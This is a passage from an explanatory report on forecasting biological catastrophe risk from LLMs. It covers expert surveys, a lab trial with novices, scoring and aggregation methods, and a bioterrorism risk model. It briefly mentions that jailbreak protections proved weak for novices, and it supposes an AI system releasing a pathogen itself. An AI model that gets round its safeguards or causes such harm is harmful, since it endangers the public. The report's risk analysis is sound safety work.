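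The median forecast rose by 0.95 percentage points if half of non-experts could synthesise the virus. The two safeguards lowered it by 0.85 points, or about 90% of the increase. But if major economies had passed screening laws, their governments would be taking the threat seriously and would probably have taken other precautions too. Those precautions may account for some of the reduction.

Participants may also have assumed that safeguards would work. If jailbreak protections remain as weak as the novices' reports in the computer-based study suggest, forecasts based on that assumption will overstate the safeguards' benefit. The direction of the result is still informative, because experts who expected AI to raise the risk also thought that ordinary, available measures could reverse most of the increase.

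### What "human-caused" includes

The 0.3% baseline is the forecast chance of a human-caused epidemic, whether or not AI played a part, although it is often taken for the chance of an AI-enabled attack. "Human-caused" ordinarily includes accidents as well as attacks.

One participant in the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a platform for public forecasts, expected most of the danger to come from an accidental release at an existing laboratory. The participant argued that states and terrorist groups have cheaper and better options than engineered pathogens, and that a lone attacker might be more willing to use a pathogen but would almost inevitably fail for lack of knowledge and materials.

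The interpretation of the fivefold rise from 0.3% to 1.5% depends on how much of the risk comes from accidents. Suppose a forecaster attributes 0.2 points of the baseline to accidents and 0.1 to attacks, and believes that AI affects only attacks. For the total to reach 1.5%, the risk of an attack has to rise thirteenfold, from 0.1% to 1.3%. Another forecaster might think that AI also raises the risk of accidents, by drawing more inexperienced people into work with viruses. Both would have given the same two answers, but they would want different precautions, because safeguards against malicious users do little to prevent accidents in careless laboratories.

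### The 2022 tournament

The institute had previously asked about biological risk in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. In the tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made predictions about threats to humanity. It ended the month before ChatGPT was released, so participants made their predictions before most people had used an LLM.

Participants first made their own forecasts and then discussed them in groups. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for a second round of debate, and finally showed everyone the other groups' arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts each time. Because of this procedure, the paper calls the results the "gold standard" for estimating future biological catastrophes and puts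 the burden of proof on anyone who would start from different figures.

Williams, who also led the 2025 study, reports the biological results in the post *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* The figures that follow are all median probabilities for the period to 2100.

| Event | Biorisk experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| An engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity within five years | 10.25% | 4% |
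| A non-engineered pathogen does so | 8.14% | 3.63% |
| An engineered pathogen kills at least 10% within five years | 3% | 0.8% |
| A non-engineered pathogen does so | 0.85% | 1% |
| An engineered pathogen leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 1% | 0.01% |
| A non-engineered pathogen does so | 0.01% | 0.0018% |

Experts and superforecasters nearly agreed about natural catastrophes, where they could base their estimates on centuries of epidemics. For extinction by an engineered pathogen, which has no precedent, the experts' median was a hundred times the superforecasters'. That gap is based on very few people, since only 14 of the 80 experts specialised in biological risk and only seven of those completed the final survey. The organisers kept the questions about extinction and 10% mortality out of the main tournament because written arguments about them could have been an information hazard.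 Participants instead answered them in surveys without giving reasons, which leaves little explanation for the largest disagreement.

Forecasters who recorded their reasons disagreed about which past events to count. Some wanted to count only successful uses of biological weapons, which gives a rate of zero for most questions. Others wanted to include attempts and suspected cases, or occasions when someone might have used such a weapon had one been available. Forecasters also disagreed about how hard it is to create a pathogen that is both lethal and transmissible, and about whether anyone would deploy it successfully. Many doubted that states or terrorists would want a weapon they could not aim. Others replied that indiscriminate harm might appeal to a state without nuclear weapons or to someone who wanted to kill everyone, and that technology might make such weapons cheaper or easier to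 target.

The experts were not consistently more worried than the superforecasters when asked about specific events. The experts expected 3.4 biological attacks with at least 1,000 deaths by 2050, and the superforecasters expected two. But the superforecasters gave higher forecasts for attacks with more than 100,000 deaths. Their medians were 0.038 for attacks by non-state groups and 0.15 for attacks by states, while the experts' median was zero for both.

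The superforecasters' two figures, added together and divided by 28 years, come to about 0.7% a year. In 2025, the median expert gave less than half that, 0.3%, for all kinds of human-caused epidemic above the same threshold. The panels were different and medians can't strictly be added, but the comparison gives no sign that LLMs had raised baseline forecasts by 2025.

The experts' estimate of zero is hard to reconcile with the 3% chance they gave that an engineered pathogen will kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. Williams suggests that participants may not have connected their overall estimates to their estimates of particular routes. They may instead have been thinking of routes that none of the questions covered, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen itself. The later deadline could also explain part of the difference. A reader who saw only one of these answers would misunderstand what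 the experts believed.

Williams also identified a weakness in the design. The tournament collected all-things-considered forecasts, in which each participant assumed some mix of future policies without stating it. Williams proposed asking for risks conditional on particular policies, as the 2025 study then did.

### The one-in-five figure

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (July 2026) gave a much larger number. It reported that experts from around the world put the chance at one in five that, within five years, AI would either acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm on a scale "that could kill millions". The figure comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 AI experts by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland.

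The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Boddie, Watson and colleagues had earlier used the method to survey bioweapons experts in *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (2015). Their survey, which did not cover LLMs, examined whether biological weapons would threaten national security and how far legitimate research was at risk of misuse, an assessment they called "fraught with uncertainty".

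Saeri and colleagues asked experts about 24 risks from AI. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to late 2030. They assigned an average of 21.0% (95% interval 15.1% to 27.5%) to catastrophic harm from the category that includes biological weapons, assuming that governments and companies took no additional precautions. The average fell to 12% with "pragmatic" precautions, which the researchers left largely undefined.

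Spread evenly over five years, 21% is about 4.6% a year, or 15 times the baseline in the 2025 study. The two numbers are nevertheless compatible, because they describe different things:

- **The category.** It combines biological weapons with chemical, nuclear and autonomous weapons, and with cyberattacks. Nobody gave a separate figure for biology.
- **The threshold.** An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, or more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy or privacy. A wave of cyberattacks that killed no one could qualify, whereas an epidemic that killed 200,000 people would not have qualified on deaths alone.
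- **The average.** Saeri and colleagues report means, and Williams and colleagues report medians. In the invented example of five experts above, the median was 0.3% but the mean would be about 2.3%, because one high answer pulls it up.
- **The respondents.** Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about. Between 34 and 163 people rated each one, so the 21% is not the average view of all 272.

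"Could kill millions" is a poor summary of the result because mass death is only one of several ways to reach the threshold. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies, and warn that small changes in the definitions could move a risk across their 10% reference line. They also note that the 2022 tournament produced probabilities of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, partly because it defined a catastrophe as requiring 800 million deaths.

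The survey is useful for ranking AI risks against each other, which was its purpose, but the 21% figure has almost no value as an estimate of biological risk. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked near the top for severity, and 26.8% of the experts named them among their three main concerns, a larger share than for any other risk.

### Who takes part

Critics of all these exercises point out that people who agree to spend hours thinking about catastrophe may already be unusually worried about it. This criticism applies most clearly to the 2022 tournament, for which the institute recruited some experts through organisations concerned with existential risk. Eight of the 14 biorisk experts were graduate students. About 42% of all the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which gives high priority to preventing catastrophes.

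When a reader questioned whether the biorisk experts represented the field, a member of the team agreed, in a reply beneath Williams's post, that they were probably more concerned about catastrophic risks than, for example, people attending the Global Health Security Conference would be. The team member added that it was unclear what a representative sample would look like, because nobody has a list of all biosecurity experts to draw from. The institute then amended the post to say that the group was unlikely to represent the field.

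In 2025 the institute looked for participants with established credentials in biology and biosecurity, which addresses part of the criticism. But it invited about 1,500 experts, telling them to expect five to 15 hours of work, and only about 3% finished. Experts who considered the subject overblown had little reason to give up that much time, so the sample probably leans towards those who were alarmed. This isn't certain, because some alarmed experts may have been too busy.

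The institute invited the superforecasters for their record in geopolitical forecasting, not for any interest in pathogens, yet their results resembled the experts'. If the expert group had included enough unusually worried people to greatly inflate its answers, the two groups should have differed more, as they did over extinction in 2022. This is only a partial check, because the superforecasters also chose to take part and generalists may defer to specialists on technical matters.

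Selection is a greater problem for the survey by Saeri and colleagues. They contacted 826 people directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. Participants chose which risks they knew enough about to rate, and the researchers acknowledge that people may be especially concerned about the risks they work on. They defend using specialists by arguing that a generalist could not tell 24 technical risks apart, but concede that forecasters with a proven record might give better-calibrated probabilities.

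One alternative is to ask a much wider group. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers to find out whether a public debate dominated by a few powerful voices reflects the profession's opinions. A survey that large reaches people who would never volunteer for a panel on catastrophe, but most respondents will know little about virology, so it cannot replace a panel of biologists.

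### Shared assumptions and anchors

Averaging many forecasts partly cancels out the mistakes that differ from person to person, but not the ones everyone shares. Most of the 2025 participants, for example, forecast that LLMs would match the top virologists years later than they actually did, and doubling the panel would almost certainly have given the same wrong date. Their estimates of harm may also contain shared errors, for instance about how many people would attempt an attack, but test results can't be used to find those errors in the same way.

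Discussion among participants can correct misunderstandings and bring out facts that only one person knew, but it can also draw everyone towards the first plausible number. Delphi surveys keep answers anonymous so that participants do not simply follow the most senior person. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, however, participants saw charts of the whole group's ratings and found their own earlier answers already filled in, both of which make it easy to stay near an existing number.

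This tendency to stay near a starting number is called anchoring. In the 2025 study, participants gave a baseline and then estimated how 13 scenarios would change it. Someone whose baseline was ten times too high may well have carried that error into every scenario. The ratio between two answers can then be accurate even if both answers are wrong, which is a reason to trust "about five times higher" more than 0.3% or 1.5%. But a long list of scenarios may lead participants to think each one should change their answer, which would inflate the ratio.

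A response scale can also anchor answers. With five levels of harm and 100 points to distribute, an expert who had no idea what to expect and spread the points evenly would give catastrophe 20%. The average for weapons and cyberattacks was 21%. The experts' average severity was 3.49 out of 5, whereas an even split would have produced 3, so they did not simply divide their points equally. But they gave all 24 risks, which ranged from privacy to weapons, at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with precautions in place. This suggests that the scale encouraged them to assign some points to every level.

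Saeri and colleagues took some steps against such effects. They tested the scale on six experts who explained their reasoning aloud, and they raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. They kept the description of "pragmatic" precautions short because a specific spending figure might have anchored the experts' answers. They acknowledge that, as a result, different experts probably imagined different policies.

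### Very small probabilities

Few people have practice distinguishing a risk of one in 1,000 from one in 10,000. An error of half a percentage point would go unnoticed in an election forecast, but it would more than double a baseline of 0.3%. Many people also round. The tournament's experts gave a median of zero for attacks with more than 100,000 deaths, so at least half of those who answered had entered zero. They probably meant that such an attack was too unlikely to need a decimal place, not that it was impossible. For a harm on this scale, though, differences of a fraction of a percentage point are important.

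Rounding can also push estimates up. A participant who thinks of 1% as the smallest natural way to say "very unlikely" may use it for events whose likelihoods differ by a factor of a hundred. The experts gave no reasons for their 1% for extinction by an engineered pathogen, so nobody can tell whether it was a considered estimate or just a way of saying "very unlikely".

The institute guards against stray answers mainly by reporting medians, which a single extreme response can't move far. Medians don't correct for rounding, however, when most of the panel rounds the same way. Shorter time horizons and more concrete events should help, and the 2025 study used both. The institute has said it is also working on better methods for low-probability forecasts.

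Forecasting tournaments normally reward accuracy, but that incentive is weak for rare catastrophes. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blogger's commentary on the 2022 results, notes that if humanity reaches 2100 without an AI catastrophe, nobody will know whether a forecast of 3% or 0.4% was better. Researchers can instead check how accurate the same people were on questions that resolved sooner. This did not show whose long-run forecasts were better in the tournament, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk.

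## Checking experts against results and combining their answers

Nobody can yet score a forecast about an epidemic in 2028, but some of forecasters' other predictions about AI and biology can now be checked against results. Two of these were wrong in opposite directions.

### Two errors in opposite directions

In the 2025 survey by Williams and colleagues, experts expected LLMs to match top virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test only after 2030, but o3 did so within months. They were probably wrong about more than this one test. Most expected the capabilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040, but the Forecasting Research Institute thinks it likely that LLMs had already reached another of them, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

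A later panel made the opposite mistake. In August 2025 Active Site approached the Forecasting Research Institute about its laboratory trial, which was still running. The institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of the novices would complete all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | LLMs and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, whole panel | 12% | 27% |
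| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. If the 27% estimate had been right, about 21 of the 77 people with LLMs would have finished, but only four did.

The actual results are imprecise too, because so few people finished. By a standard calculation, four completions out of 77 fit a true success rate of about 2% to 13%, and five out of 76 fit about 3% to 14%. The panel's estimate of 12% for the internet group is within sampling error, but its estimate of 27% for the LLM group is far outside it.

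The virologists' forecasts of the number of finishers were the least accurate, perhaps because people who have done a procedure for years forget how hard it was to learn. They may have been the most accurate about how much LLMs would help. Their two median forecasts imply a 1.3-fold gain, compared with a twofold gain for the superforecasters. The pooled analysis by Hong and colleagues estimated a 1.32-fold gain for the core sequence, but that estimate is too uncertain to rule out a doubling, so we cannot tell from the trial which group judged the effect of LLMs better. There is clearer evidence from the trial that the virologists underestimated the difficulty of the work.

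Even the ranking of the groups is uncertain. When the institute compared the virologists with everyone else, the P value was 0.065 for the LLM forecasts and 0.179 for the internet forecasts. For superforecasters against all the experts, the values were 0.239 and 0.727. All four are above the usual threshold of 0.05. When the institute repeatedly drew random samples from its own respondents, the three groups kept the same order in more than 75% of the samples. The superforecasters probably forecast the trial better, but one trial and 17 virologists are not enough to establish that generalists forecast this kind of question better than specialists.

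The panel's error and the benchmark error don't cancel out, because one concerned a date and the other a success rate, and the institute surveyed a different panel each time. They do suggest a weakness in how people connected models' benchmark performance with novices' success. By the second survey, models had beaten virologists on written tests, and many forecasters seem to have assumed that novices would benefit accordingly. The trial co-author who wrote for METR similarly reads the trial result as a sign that the risk at the time was lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks alone. There is no obvious simple correction for expert forecasts, since assuming that AI will always do more than experts expect would have improved the benchmark forecasts but made the trial forecasts worse.

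### How the panel revised its view of the risk

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked the panel for the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, having seen the trial's results and each other's forecasts. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The institute's summary says most forecasters lowered their estimates, but its own counts show 26 did, 30 made no change and nine raised theirs. The 35 who changed their estimates clearly tended to lower them, since coin tosses would produce a split this uneven less than 1% of the time. The size of the fall is less certain, because two figures for the original median of all 77 forecasters differ by as much as the fall itself. The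 main text gives 0.3%, but a footnote implies that the median was 0.2% for all 77 and 0.3% only for the 65 who came back.

The institute then asked the panel to suppose that someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 25% of the LLM group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, a fivefold uplift, the panel's median forecast for the chance of an outbreak was 0.7%. If half the participants succeeded, it was 1.3%. The panel expected lower success rates than these, with a median forecast for the LLM group of 7% in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 trial.

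### Why the baseline was still 0.3%

The later panel's median starting estimate of 0.3% is puzzling. In the 2025 survey, the median expert also put the annual risk at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if LLMs matched the top virologists on VCT. LLMs had done so by the time the later panel answered.

The definition of harm changed between the surveys, which makes the difference in their answers harder to explain. The later survey also counted outbreaks that killed fewer than 100,000 people but did $1 trillion of damage, so its answers should have been slightly higher.

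The exact wording of the condition doesn't help much either. A memo on the survey by Williams and colleagues describes the condition as a result achieved in the first quarter of 2026, which, taken literally, excludes a result from April 2025. But an LLM that reached the threshold almost a year early should have worried the experts at least as much.

The disappointing trial also cannot explain the panel's estimate of 0.3%, because the panel gave that estimate before learning the outcome. The trial can explain only the later fall to 0.2%.

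A more promising explanation is that the panels had different members. The 0.3% in 2025 was the experts' median, whereas the later figure covers the whole panel, 39% of whom were superforecasters. Williams reported that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament generally gave lower estimates of biological risk than the specialists did. However, the two groups gave similar answers in the 2025 survey.

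The spread of the later answers also rules out a median of 1.5% among the 47 biosecurity experts and virologists, whatever the rest of the panel answered. With that median, at least 24 of them would have answered 1.5% or more. But three-quarters of the whole panel answered 1% or less, so only about 19 people can have gone above 1%. The later experts might still have started out less worried than the 2025 experts and raised their estimates to 0.3% after seeing o3's results. The survey did not collect their earlier opinions, which would be needed to check this.

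New safeguards might explain part of the gap. Several companies strengthened theirs in 2025, and the 2025 experts had expected strict safeguards to remove most of the added risk. But their forecast also assumed compulsory screening of genetic orders, so partial measures should have had a smaller effect. Some of the later panel may also not have known about o3's result, or may have decided that the test mattered less than it had seemed to when the result was hypothetical.

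The best explanation is probably that people move further in response to an imagined result than to a real one. The later panel shows signs of this. Its members at first expected about 27% of LLM users to finish and put the risk of an outbreak at 0.3%. When asked to imagine that 25% had finished, they gave a median risk of 0.7%, more than twice as high, even though the imagined success rate was slightly lower than the one they already expected. A hypothetical question focuses respondents on one alarming fact, which in an ordinary forecast they would weigh against everything else they know.

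If this is right, the 1.5% shows that experts found the VCT scenario alarming, but it poorly predicted what they would believe once it happened. The cleanest test would be to ask the original 46 experts the original question again. Until someone does, we can't conclude from the later 0.3% that o3's result changed nobody's mind.

### How to score a forecast

Comparing forecasters requires a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. A rule is "proper" if people can expect their best score by reporting what they believe. The Brier score, a common example, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

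The Brier score is poor at separating small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives a 0.1% chance of a large outbreak next year and another gives 1%. If no outbreak occurs, they score 0.000001 and 0.0001, both nearly perfect. If one does occur, they score 0.998 and 0.980, both very poor and almost the same, even though the second forecaster thought an outbreak was ten times as likely as the first did.

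The logarithmic score deals with this better. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. After an outbreak, the two forecasters would score 6.9 and 4.6, so the one who had called it almost impossible would do much worse. After a quiet year they would score 0.001 and 0.010, a small difference, because no scoring rule can extract much information from a year without an outbreak.

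Forecasts of quantities, such as the percentage of novices who will finish, need a different kind of scoring rule. People usually give these forecasts as quantiles, which are values they expect the answer to fall below with a stated probability. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that fewer than 20% of novices will succeed. One standard rule gives 0.1 penalty points for each percentage point by which the result falls below 20%, and 0.9 for each percentage point above it. A result of 5% would add 1.5 penalty points, and a result of 35% would add 13.5. The larger penalty discourages forecasters from setting the upper limit too low, while the smaller one discourages them from setting it too high to be informative.

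The Forecasting Research Institute used the s-score, a rule of this general kind, to rank its panel on 12 questions connected with the trial. The top fifth consisted of ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists.

### Median, mean and geometric mean

Five hypothetical forecasters put the annual risk of a large outbreak at 0.005%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 5%. This spread is realistic, because the trial panel's estimates had a lower quartile of 0.005%, a median of 0.3% and an upper quartile of 1%. There are three common ways to combine such estimates into one number.

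The median is the middle answer, 0.3%. The mean is the total divided by five, 1.3%. The geometric mean of odds uses the odds for each answer, which are the probability of the event divided by the probability that it will not happen. A 5% chance, for example, has odds of 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying the five odds together, taking the fifth root and converting the result back to a probability gives 0.24%.

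The mean of the five answers is more than five times their geometric mean of odds. Changing one answer at a time shows why.

| Change to the panel | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 1.3% | 0.24% |
| Highest answer is 50%, not 5% | 0.3% | 10.3% | 0.43% |
| Lowest answer is 0.00005%, not 0.005% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 0.10% |
| Lowest answer is zero | 0.3% | 1.3% | 0% |

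The mean depends heavily on the highest answer and hardly at all on the lowest. The geometric mean of odds responds to both, and a single zero reduces it to zero whatever the other answers are. People in this field often enter zero when they mean "very unlikely", so an analyst who uses this method has to set a minimum answer, and the choice of minimum can change the result. The median stays the same when the highest or lowest answer becomes more extreme, even if the lowest becomes zero. This limits the effect of careless answers, but also of well-founded alarm.

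Whether to use the mean or the median depends on the decision. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention needs to know the expected harm. If it has no reason to think one forecaster is more likely to be right than another, it should use the mean probability. For an outbreak that kills 100,000 people, the mean implies about 1,280 expected deaths a year and the median implies 300. A budget based on the median would give no weight to the possibility that the most worried forecaster is right. But the mean is only a sound basis for a budget if that forecaster's answer was serious, so the government should find out the reasons for it before spending the money.

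The median is better for describing what a typical expert thinks, or for following the same panel over time. The geometric mean of odds is better for an analyst who wants one best guess from people with similar information and skill. It treats answers ten times too high and ten times too low as roughly equal and opposite mistakes. That is reasonable if the forecasters differ mainly because of random error, but much less so if they disagree about how the world works.

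Some decisions depend on a threshold. If a precaution is worthwhile only when the annual risk is at least 1%, the mean is high enough to justify it, but the other two averages are not. Knowing that two of the five forecasters put the risk at 1% or more, and why, would then be more useful than choosing among the three averages.

News reports rarely explain which summary they use. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported the 12% from the survey by Saeri and colleagues and added that the experts "aren't hedging". The 12% is a mean. Four experts who answered 2% and one who answered 52% would also average 12%, so readers cannot tell from the mean alone how confident or united the experts were.

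### Weighting experts by performance

All of these summaries weight everyone's answers equally. Roger Cooke's Classical Model instead gives more weight to experts who have shown they can judge their own uncertainty. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call it the best-known method of this kind.

Experts answer the questions of interest as well as "seed" questions from their own field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. For each one, an expert typically gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. The analyst then calculates two scores.

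The calibration score measures whether the true answers fall where the expert said they would. If a perfectly calibrated expert answers 20 seed questions, about one true answer should fall below the expert's 5th percentile, nine between the 5th and the 50th, nine between the 50th and the 95th, and one above the 95th. The score is a P value, which *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* describes as the level at which one would falsely reject the hypothesis that the expert's probabilities were accurate.

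Suppose one expert's actual counts are 2, 8, 8 and 2. Four answers fell outside the expert's 90% ranges instead of the expected two, which could easily be bad luck, and the calibration score is about 0.62. A second expert's counts are 4, 6, 5 and 5. Nine answers fell outside the ranges, so this expert was badly overconfident, and the score is about 0.0009.

Calibration alone would reward vagueness, so the information score measures how far an expert narrows down the possibilities. In the formula set out in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026), it compares the expert's probabilities with an even spread over the whole plausible range:

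information = average over questions of Σ *p* × ln(*p* / *r*)

Here *p* is the probability between two neighbouring percentiles, and *r* is the share of the range between them. If a quantity could be anywhere from 0 to 100, an expert who puts the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles at 5, 50 and 95 scores zero, because those values describe an even spread. An expert who puts them at 10, 20 and 40 scores about 0.88.

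Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off receive no weight. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the highest score on the seed questions, scoring it as if it came from another expert. An expert cannot make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges. In the example, the better-calibrated expert would receive about 99.7% of the weight even if the overconfident expert's information score were twice as high.

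Poor calibration is common. In 33 applications of Cooke's method between 2006 and March 2015, Colson and Cooke found that fewer than one-third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. Overall, combinations that weighted experts by performance were more accurate and more informative than those that weighted them equally. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an earlier comparison of 45 cases, in which Cooke's method beat equal weighting in 44 and beat both equal weighting and the single best expert in 27.

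The 44 out of 45 result overstates the advantage of performance weighting. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* points out that the comparison judged the methods by the product of calibration and information, which Cooke's method also uses to set its weights. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites other evidence that equal weights do about as well as the alternatives, or only slightly worse. The fairest test is performance on questions that weren't used to set the weights. Performance weighting is worth trying where good seed questions exist, but equal weighting is a reasonable fallback.

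Good seed questions are hard to find for AI-enabled biological risk because they should draw on the same judgement as the real question. Asking how many novices will complete a laboratory exercise tests whether someone understands laboratory work and LLMs, but not whether that person can estimate how many people want to cause an epidemic. The choice of questions can also determine who counts as an expert. In one experiment described in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, teachers at a technical institution scored significantly better than their students on technical items. The virologists in the trial panel also had deep technical knowledge, but the institute asked them to predict what beginners would do.

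Related seed questions cause another problem. If a panel answers 12 questions about one trial, a forecaster who overestimates the novices will probably be wrong on most of them for the same reason. The 12 answers then provide much less evidence than 12 separate tests would, and scoring them as independent penalizes that one mistake too heavily. The weights in Cooke's method depend on the exact calibration scores, not just on the ranking of the experts, so these scoring errors directly affect the combined forecast.

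### Does accuracy carry over to rare catastrophes?

Favouring accurate forecasters assumes that skill on questions with known answers carries over to the question that matters. Before they knew the results, the trial panel's 15 most accurate members gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole panel. Afterwards, their median was 0.10%. Relying on them would have lowered the estimate somewhat but would not have settled the disagreement, because the middle half of their original answers ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a seventyfold range.

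The 2022 tournament found no link between short-run accuracy and views on existential risk. Later results from the Forecasting Research Institute help explain why short-run scores may be a weak guide. When these results were published, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Individual superforecasters and experts were far more accurate than educated members of the public, but they failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the existing trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, so predicting more of the same worked well.

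Predicting little change fails when something does change. On four questions about AI progress, superforecasters gave what happened an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from the experts. They put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, compared with the experts' 8.6%. The same caution may have helped superforecasters with the laboratory trial, where the dramatic outcome did not occur. A biological catastrophe would be a dramatic change, so a record earned mostly when little changed is weak evidence of who would predict one.

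Someone who checks how often similar events have happened, reads the question carefully and admits uncertainty is likely to forecast better on most subjects. So a good record is a reason to take a person's forecast more seriously, especially about the parts of the problem that resemble past questions. But when two people's estimates of the chance of a catastrophe differ a hundredfold, a better record is a weak reason to accept one over the other.

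The evidence for combining forecasts is stronger. In the tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. There was weak evidence that it beat the formula that predicted no change, but it did not beat the one that extended the trend. This evidence also comes from short-run questions, but individual mistakes should partly cancel out on other questions too.

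More laboratory trials would test judgement about AI and biology better than another set of forecasts for 2100. The METR post proposes running such trials about every six months and puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million. It also says the forecasts collected before the trial gave readers a useful reference point. Without those forecasts, people could have claimed afterwards that they had expected the novices to fail.

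In the panel's forecast for a 2026 trial, the middle half of answers for the LLM group ran only from 6% to 7.5%, close to the 5.2% the forecasters had just seen. In a trial of the same size, the difference between 6% and 7.5% is about one person. The forecasters agreed closely on their best guesses, but chance alone could produce a result well outside that range, even if models had not improved.

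### What structured discussion adds

Delphi surveys rely on anonymity to stop participants from simply following the most senior person. The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") allows more direct discussion. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, explains how to run it.

Each expert first looks into the question and answers it privately. For a quantity, the expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and a percentage for how confident they are that the truth lies between the two limits. The group then sees everyone's answers and discusses why they differ, with the help of a facilitator. After the discussion, each expert makes a second private estimate. The organisers combine these second estimates mathematically, so the experts don't have to agree on one answer.

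Asking for the limits before the best guess makes people consider how wrong they might be before they settle on a number. The first private answer records what each person believed before hearing the others, and the second lets them change their minds without having to defend the change. Organisers can also combine the protocol with Cooke's method by adding seed questions and weighting the final answers by performance.

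For biological risk, discussion probably helps most by exposing differences in what people think they are forecasting. One expert may answer 0.005% because they are thinking only of terrorist attacks, while another answers 1% because they include laboratory accidents. Averaging the two would answer neither question. Ten minutes of discussion could reveal the misunderstanding, and both experts could then forecast the same event. Discussion helps much less with a real disagreement over, say, how many groups would use a pathogen if they had one, because neither side has the evidence to persuade the other.

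Convergence among experts is hard to interpret. The trial panel's forecasts of an outbreak were noticeably closer together in the second survey, and the institute suggests that both the trial's results and seeing other people's forecasts contributed. Narrowing caused by the trial would mean the panel had learned something about the world, but seeing other forecasts may simply have led some people to move towards the middle, which would make the panel look more certain without giving it any new information. Showing half the panel only the trial's results, and the other half both the results and everyone's forecasts, would separate the two effects.

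## Turning a capability result into a probability of harm

A forecaster who puts the annual risk at 0.3% has weighed up how many people would attempt an attack, how many would succeed and what would follow, but the final number shows none of that reasoning. Risk modellers estimate the parts separately and then multiply them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which is to choose a plausible route to harm, split it into measurable steps and put a number on each. The simplest formula, from *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), has three terms:

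expected deaths per year = attacks per year × chance that an attack succeeds × deaths per successful attack

If an attack is attempted once every 20 years, one attempt in ten succeeds, and each success kills 100,000 people, the expected toll is 500 deaths a year. An AI model that doubled the chance of success would raise the expected toll to 1,000.

The fullest public model of this kind for biology is probably the one in Luca Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit research organisation. It covers only attacks in which lone actors (one to five people not directed by any organisation or state) use a virus that spreads between people. An outbreak counts as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years, a tenth of the threshold in the 2025 survey by Williams and colleagues.

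### The six inputs

Righetti divides potential attackers into three groups by training, because the groups differ greatly in size and skill.

| Input | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with the training and enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | Statistics |
| Share who could do the laboratory work | 20% | 1% | 0.05% | Expert judgement |
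| Share of those who would overcome practical obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% | Comparison cases, then judgement |
| Share who would try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million | A few past cases, then assumption |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% | Expert judgement, partly private |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | History of natural epidemics |

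The number of people is the most reliable input. Righetti started with American figures for degrees and wealth, adjusted for outdated skills, and scaled the result up to the whole world.

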